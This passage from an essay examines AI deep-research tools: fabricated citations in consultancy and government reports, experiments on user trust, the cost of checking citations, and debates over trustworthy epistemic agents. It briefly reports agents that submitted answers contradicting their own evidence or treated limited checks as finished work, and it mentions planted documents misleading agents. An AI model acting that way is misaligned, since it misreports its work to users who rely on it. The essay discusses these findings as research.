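Rest of World describes two other government cases but doesn't mention any checks on either document before publication. Researchers at a German public university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were wrong. In the United States, the Make America Healthy Again report on children's health cited studies that don't exist. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours.

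Outsiders found the errors in all these cases. Mistakes that an organization catches before publication don't make the news, so these cases don't show that internal checks usually fail.

### Do readers open the sources?

Most readers don't look for errors in a report. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link in it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Summaries may appear more often for simple questions, which could explain part of that difference. Someone who orders a long report may also check more carefully than someone doing a quick search, but has many more links to check.

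Citations can reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

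Sources can also make people less likely to rely on incorrect answers, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 participants. The two results are compatible if sources help the people who use them and falsely reassure everyone else.

A warning beside a doubtful claim may work better than a link. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people compared products using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model finished faster and chose about as accurately when its information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Color-coding the less certain information helped them spot considerably more errors. This works only if the system can identify its doubtful claims.

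People also seem to learn less from a finished synthesis than from their own search. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. People learned about a practical subject, such as growing vegetables, from a language model or from web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used the language model wrote sparser, less original advice, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. This happened even when both groups received the same basic facts. Adding web links to the model's answers didn't solve the problem, because people who already had a summary weren't motivated to explore the sources.

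This matters less to someone who only wants to know which tablets to buy than to someone who has to sign a report and needs to notice when something in it looks wrong. Rudge caught the invented book because he already knew the field. The experiments measured the advice people wrote and did not test whether they could spot errors, but shallower knowledge is unlikely to make errors easier to spot.

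### What checking costs

Suppose the magnesium reader would need 12 hours to research the question herself, but only one hour to order and read a deep-research report, so the tool saves her 11 hours. If the report has 60 citations and she takes five minutes to open each page, find the passage and compare it with the claim, checking them all takes five hours and she still saves six. If each citation takes 11 minutes, checking takes all 11 hours she would have saved.

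The number of citations matters just as much. The Google reports in the audit by Rao and colleagues averaged about 113 links each. Checking that many at five minutes apiece would take her more than nine hours and leave her a saving of about an hour and a half. Citations like KPMG's, with no web addresses and inaccurate titles, would take much longer to check.

Checking that the claims are true, and not just that the pages support them, would take far longer. A user who wanted to be that sure of every sentence would usually do better to research the question herself.

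At an assumed A$200 an hour, having a junior employee check the Australian report for a 40-hour week would have cost Deloitte A$8,000. The refund alone cost it A$97,587. If the check would have caught all the errors, it was worth paying for as long as Deloitte saw more than about an 8% chance of having to give that money back. The damage to its reputation makes the case for checking stronger, so a firm that skips this work either thinks errors are very unlikely or expects nobody to notice them.

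### Checking a sample

A cheaper option is to check a few citations at random. The chance of missing every bad one is the chance that the first pick is good, multiplied by the chance that the second is also good, and so on. For five of the 33 KPMG citations that GPTZero could trace, 14 of which didn't support the claim, this is:

19/33 × 18/32 × 17/31 × 16/30 × 15/29 ≈ 5%

So a checker would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim in five checks, or about 25 minutes of work. The table gives the same calculation for other documents, assuming that the checker recognizes any bad citation she sees.

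| Document | Bad citations | Chance of finding one in 5 checks | In 10 checks | In 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canada's loyalty study | 16 of 27 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| KPMG's AI report | 14 of 33 | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| South Africa's draft policy | 6 of 67 | 38% | 64% | 89% |
| ENISA's threat report | 26 of 492 | 24% | 42% | 67% |

Checking a sample of footnotes works very well when a report is full of errors, and there is little excuse for publishing such a report without trying it. Sampling is much weaker when errors are rare. Someone would have had to check about 53 footnotes in the ENISA report to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Finding no errors in a sample of 20 footnotes from a long report is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

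A random sample also gives every citation the same chance of being checked, regardless of its importance. If the case for magnesium depends on three trials out of 60 citations, ten random checks have less than a 50% chance of including any of them. The reader should open all three first and then sample from the rest.

One bad citation is evidence that others may be bad too, so correcting it isn't enough. The journalist who contacted Australia's employment department listed four faulty sources, and Deloitte found more once it reviewed the whole report.

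### Who is answerable?

*Delegated Reasoning and Epistemic Accountability in Human–Machine Cognition* (2026) compares a researcher who uses a language model to the head of a laboratory, who answers for what the laboratory publishes even though junior scientists do much of the work. The paper argues that verifying a claim means accepting responsibility for its truth, and that the model can't share that responsibility. On this view, delegation is negligent when a person could have verified a claim but didn't, whether a human or a machine produced it.

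This seems right for the KPMG report if nobody opened the sources. But it requires more checking than ordinary research involves. None of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could verify all of their joint paper, and nobody would call them negligent for that. They had reasons to trust each other, such as their training, their past work and the reputations they could lose. A laboratory head can also ask a junior colleague how she got a result and expect an honest answer. A model's explanation of its own work is weaker evidence, so the person who signs the report has more to check.

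The paper's definitions also don't cover someone who checks carefully and still misses an error, as specialists often did in the DeepFact study. It would help if the person who signs a report stated what she had checked, for example every source behind the main recommendation and 20 others chosen at random. Readers would then know how much to rely on her signature, and she would be answerable for something she could do.

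Institutions tend to hold lower-level staff responsible for such errors. Malatsi promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance", according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). Those staff made the first mistake, but Cabinet had approved the policy twice. If ministers' approval doesn't mean that the evidence has been checked, the public should know that.

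Deloitte also wrote a C$1.6 million health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, with at least four citations to sources that don't exist. A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which replied in May 2026 that it had no power to investigate. According to Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that isn't registered with the regulator, and no registered accountant had worked on the plan. The complainant objected that the consultants benefit from the accountants' reputation without having to meet their standards.

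The province now requires bidders to disclose how they intend to use AI. That may help, but Deloitte staff in Australia hadn't followed an internal policy that already required them to tell clients about AI use. Australia's employment department had a stronger safeguard, because its final payment depended on the report meeting professional standards. A client with that kind of contract can demand money back for false citations without proving that AI produced them.

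## Google DeepMind's proposal for trustworthy epistemic agents, and its critics

One response to errors like KPMG's and Deloitte's is for users to check the output carefully, and another is to build tools that need less checking. In March 2026, researchers at Google described the properties such tools would need in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Google sells deep-research tools, so it benefits if people trust them, but the paper also describes the risks at length.

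### What makes a model an epistemic agent

Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals, such as finding out what is true, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. A deep-research tool works this independently during each run, since the user sets the question but the tool decides what to read. It shapes the information around it when someone publishes or acts on its report.

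The definition deliberately leaves out belief and understanding. In a footnote, the proposal adopts *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually leads to the truth. It cites a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, who later wrote about choosing between experts. On this view, a system can give justified answers without understanding truth or intending anything, if it reliably tracks the truth.

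The Google DeepMind researchers expect such agents to help people who know less than the person advising them. If a doctor recommended magnesium, an agent could explain the jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. It could also flag misleading claims, filter out clickbait and point out when new information contradicts something the user believes. Agents could benefit society by checking facts on a large scale, raising objections when a team agrees too quickly, and helping to record oral traditions that archives have neglected.

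These are mostly predictions, and the paper reports no experiments, though NPR's test somewhat supports the hope that agents can protect people from deception.

### The conditions for trust

An agent would have to meet three conditions to be trustworthy: competence, falsifiability and what the authors call epistemically virtuous behavior.

A competent agent can tell established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and can explain why experts disagree. It also updates what it says as the world changes. For example, if it learns that the Catholic Church has a new pope, it should revise its account of the Church's views where the new pope differs from the last one. It can also judge how far to trust other agents that give it information.

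Falsifiability means that the agent presents its claims in a way that lets people prove them wrong. A report on magnesium would set out the evidence for its conclusion, the weight given to each conflicting trial, and what would overturn the conclusion, such as a large trial with the opposite result. This account would also have to be faithful to how the agent actually reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning written out by today's models is often not faithful.

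A virtuous agent avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its conclusions when the evidence changes. Under the proposal, whether an agent is virtuous depends on what it does, regardless of its internal states.

The proposal also calls for agents to serve people's long-term interests. If a student shares her notes, for example, the agent might ask what she thinks of their structure before offering to turn them into an essay.

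The proposal includes new technical systems to support the agents. Each agent would carry a credential that identifies its developer, version and main training data. Cryptographic signatures would record who made a piece of content and who authorized it. When one agent asked another for information, both would log the exchange, and a third agent could examine the logs if two trustworthy agents disagreed.

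The institutional proposals include teaching people to question AI output and setting public limits on how often agents may err in fields such as medicine. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted.

### Which parts could someone test?

The requirement that an agent state what would change its mind is specific enough to test. If a report lists a large negative trial as evidence that would overturn its conclusion, a tester can add one to the search results and run the tool again. Testers can also remove a trial listed as heavily weighted, which should change the conclusion. They can check, too, whether an agent updates related facts after learning a new one and whether it rejects a forged signature.

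According to Marchal and colleagues, the latest deep-research agents compare findings across sources and backtrack when they find conflicts. But agents still often accepted planted claims in the MisKnow-Agent experiment, so a checking step can't be assumed to work.

Other parts of the proposal are much vaguer. The paper sets no pass marks for competence and leaves public bodies to set the limits on errors. It doesn't settle who would decide what belongs in a knowledge sanctuary when experts disagree, and it calls measuring society's epistemic health an open problem.

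Signatures would also have prevented few of the failures described. They could stop a forger from signing a page as MIT, but a new "sleep institute" could sign its own false claims, and so could the person recommending Sol Azteca on Reddit. The authors accept that such systems show where content came from but don't show that it is true.

### Epistemia

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, denies that a language model can be an epistemic agent. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo et al., 2025), he and his colleagues introduced the term *Epistemia* for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible-sounding text replaces verification.

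Loru and colleagues had six models rate 2,286 news sites. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but two of them also rated about a third of the reliable sites as unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when it saw only a site's web address, and 0.86 when it saw the homepage. People and models following the same rating procedure prioritized different criteria. The researchers concluded that models may rely on associations between words instead of standards of good journalism.

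This is weak evidence that the models weren't judging. People also rate newspapers by name, and a good reputation is a sensible reason to trust one. The keywords the models gave as explanations may not show what caused their ratings. All six models are also old.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes a broader argument that rests on how models work and applies equally to new ones. It compares human judgment with text generation at seven stages, from taking in information to making a decision. People perceive the world, remember events, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure and care about being wrong. The paper argues that a model only calculates which words are likely to come next.

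Suppose a report correctly tells the sleepless reader that magnesium does little for insomnia. She now believes something true, but on this view nobody has judged the evidence for it. The model produced a likely sentence, and she assumed it was based on a judgment. If a new trial overturned the old ones, neither she nor the model would be well placed to detect the change. A more accurate model would make the problem worse, because she would have even less reason to check the evidence herself. That is why Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that Epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and regard search and other tools as only "partial mitigations".

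### Models that check and revise

Quattrociocchi went further in a Scientific American article, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that a model can't "form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world".

The claim about checking is wrong for a model with tools, whatever one thinks about beliefs. In Rao and colleagues' tests, models used a link-testing program to correct their own citations. They relied on the program to test the links, much as a person relies on a browser.

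Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether a model's conclusions depend on the evidence it is given. They asked agents 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, using the original data, data without the evidence for the answer, and data edited to support a different answer.

Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data, so they could often recall the answer or work it out by elimination. In just 41% of cases, they got the original answer right, reacted when the evidence disappeared and followed the evidence when it was reversed. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still gave it as the answer because it was "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

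But on ten questions about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when the researchers hid the genes' names. So the agents could follow the data, but their prior knowledge often kept them from doing so. Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. A biologist who saw one dataset contradict a well-known fact might suspect a labelling error, though she ought to mention the conflict.

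Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the edited data only changed which words were likely to come next. But if a model can follow the evidence 93% of the time by calculating likely words, its use of that method doesn't show that it can't follow evidence.

The failure they warned about is still common. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved 20 molecules, including the correct one, and then guessed without consulting the list. Another agent noticed that its proposed molecule didn't fit the measurements but submitted it anyway. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, describes agents that treated limited checks as proof that they had finished the whole task. The agents could retry up to five times, but every submission was incomplete or fell short of the standard a scientist would expect.

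Better procedures can make it easier to see when an agent revises its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating how the results had changed its beliefs. A protocol that required such updates linked every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. The first agent may have revised its beliefs without recording it, and a written update may not reflect what determined the answer. But a reviewer can at least compare each update with the evidence cited for it.

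### Is reliability enough?

A reliabilist cares much less about whether a model truly judges than about how often it is right. It is sensible to rely on an accurate thermometer, even though it has no beliefs about the weather.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, offer a different reply. They accept the warning about fluent text but think Quattrociocchi's team unfairly compared a person who has colleagues, instruments and institutions with a language model that has none of these. People on their own also mistake correlation for cause and express too much confidence. Science corrects many of these errors through written records, replication and criticism, so Cabitza and Colombo would evaluate the whole arrangement in which people use a model.

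Their example compares a doctor who consults a general chatbot with one who uses the same model in a system that retrieves an accredited guideline. The system displays the guideline's wording separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the doctor to verify and sign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second doctor has much better grounds for relying on the result, even though the model is no more human. This works only if she actually verifies the claims, and the errors published by Deloitte and others show how easily a review can become a formality.

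Reliability is a better standard than resemblance to a human mind, but a single accuracy figure can't establish that a tool is reliable. A tool that does well on the ordinary web may fail, as the MisKnow-Agent systems did, once someone plants a false document. Users therefore need to know how a tool reaches its answers, which can help them predict how it will perform when conditions change.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that trustworthy systems need more than reliability. They must also recognize and communicate when they are likely to be unreliable, give users a way to evaluate their output, and treat both users and the people they affect as legitimate sources of knowledge. The first of these requirements matters most to someone reading a single report, because she can't use an average error rate to work out which sentences to doubt.

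### Who decides which sources to trust?

Gutoreva and colleagues are more concerned with what users stop doing than with what happens inside the model. When a tool gives users one finished answer instead of a list of sources, the power to judge authority moves from them to the system. They may feel they understand the subject because an explanation is always available, while losing the ability to check that explanation.

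The change is real but easy to exaggerate. Search engines already decide which pages appear first, and many users don't look much further. Handing over the judgment can also improve the result, as it did for many of the false stories in NPR's test. Depending on someone else's knowledge is often reasonable, as Hardwig argued. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that people have always used tools such as writing to extend their thinking, but they object to delegation without any structure that keeps the user involved.

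They point out that people can delegate the right number of tasks but choose the wrong ones. Suppose a tool answers 90% of chemistry questions correctly but only 50% of local history questions, while its user gets 50% of the chemistry and 90% of the history right. With equal numbers of each, she would get 70% right on her own. Delegating only the chemistry would raise that to 90%, while delegating only the history would lower it to 50%. A fluent tool makes this mistake likely because its answers sound equally confident on both subjects.

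The proposed remedies are to show where information came from, communicate uncertainty, let users compare sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. The authors haven't tested their framework, and they warn that claims based mainly on chatbots may not apply to agents that work through many steps.

### Academic tools as a way into a subject

Aaron Tay, the blogger who tested how research tools handle a retracted paper, doesn't expect them to make all of a researcher's judgments. His *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* (August 2025) argues that specialized academic tools such as Undermind, Elicit and Consensus are already useful for narrative literature reviews, which give an overview of a field. He makes no such claim for evidence synthesis, where researchers try to find and assess every relevant study using a fixed method.

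He considers the search the main improvement. The tools search repeatedly, follow citations between papers and use a language model to judge which results are relevant. They can then produce timelines, lists of influential papers, suggested reading orders and summaries of open questions. Some also show how many searches they ran and what each found, which is a small part of the audit trail that Google's researchers want.

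According to Tay, these tools almost never invent references. One way to achieve this would be to number every retrieved passage and have the model cite passages only by number. Ordinary software then replaces each number with the full citation, or flags an error if no passage has that number.

This doesn't stop a model from misdescribing a real paper. Tay estimates that even in the best deep-research tools, sources support only about 80% of the claims that cite them. He wouldn't paste a report from one of these tools into his own work, partly because he writes a literature review to lead up to his research question.

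Tay argues that individual mistakes matter less to someone who wants a general picture and plans to read the papers anyway. That is convincing when the mistake is a detail about one study, but a newcomer may never discover that the overview left out a whole school of thought. Consensus has a meter that sorts studies into yes, no and possibly answers to a question. Counting studies this way can mislead if many are weak or rely on the same data. Tay's other test showed that academic tools can also miss retractions.

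### Invisible source skew

Even a careful user with a well-designed tool depends on which sources the tool can reach. In *Invisible Source Skew* (Lawfare, 2026), Klonick and DiResta use the title phrase for the way companies' routine decisions about sources gradually change what people learn from AI. They describe how this can happen in live search, reference sites and training data.

Their example from live search is ChatGPT's sudden drops in citations to Reddit. In September 2025, Reddit's share fell from roughly 10% to 2%, and the company's stock price then dropped by more than 10%. Investors noticed, but people asking ChatGPT for advice had almost no way to know its sources had changed.

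Reference sites can go out of date without anyone announcing it. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's models, had apparently not updated an article since April 24. In August, more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. One analysis estimated that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, so its old information could reach people who had never heard of the site.

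Klonick and DiResta's example from training data is Google's $10 million winning bid for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, which include about 100 million emails. The sale wasn't final when they wrote. Working companies rarely sell such records, so models may learn about business disproportionately from companies that failed.

These examples show that sources change, but not that the answers got worse. Citing Reddit less might even help, given how easily the Cornell Tech team influenced reports with edited threads. Nobody yet knows how Spirit's emails would affect a model.

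A company's decision differs from one person's bad search mainly because it affects many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people research magnesium separately, and each has a 10% chance of missing an important trial. About 100 will miss it, and the other 900 can correct them. If they all use one tool instead, and there is a 10% chance that its maker has lost access to the journal that published the trial, the average number who miss it is still 100, but either all 1,000 miss it or none do. If they all miss it, comparing notes won't help, and their agreement may look like independent confirmation.

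Pykälä and Kaski found that reports from one tool can cite very different pages. Those reports can still all lack a source that the tool can't reach.

Newspapers and encyclopedias have always made choices that affect many readers. Klonick and DiResta argue that those choices were easier to see, since a reader knew which newspaper she was reading. Wikipedia is also very influential, but anyone can inspect its edits and the arguments behind them.

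Shared tools may also use their own output as evidence. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news, which other agents then repeat. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns that such loops can narrow the range of ideas available to people and AI, and argues that they are already making ideas more uniform. A similar loop could have started with the KPMG report, which ChatGPT and Gemini cited before KPMG took it down.

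### Where the positions disagree

Most of these writers want tools to show their sources and indicate uncertainty. They disagree most deeply about whether a user who receives reliable answers has lost anything by not judging the evidence herself. If a tool were as accurate as the best specialists, even on a web full of false pages, a reliabilist would see little reason not to depend on it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still object, because they consider skipping the evaluation harmful in itself. Accuracy tests cannot settle this disagreement, although long-term studies could show whether people who delegate research become worse at noticing errors.

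They also disagree about what to change. Google's researchers put much of their effort into the agent's competence and honesty, while Cabitza and Colombo would redesign how people work with it. Neither approach fully answers Klonick and DiResta, because an honest agent and a careful doctor can both be misled when a source is missing because a company stopped licensing it.

The remaining dispute is about how much work to leave to the user. Marchal and colleagues worry that people will find an agent unhelpful if it keeps asking them to think harder, and that long explanations may make them trust it too much. Tay assumes the user is a researcher who will go on to read the papers. For that user, a report whose citations hold up 80% of the time can be a good start, but someone who reads only the report needs a much more accurate tool.
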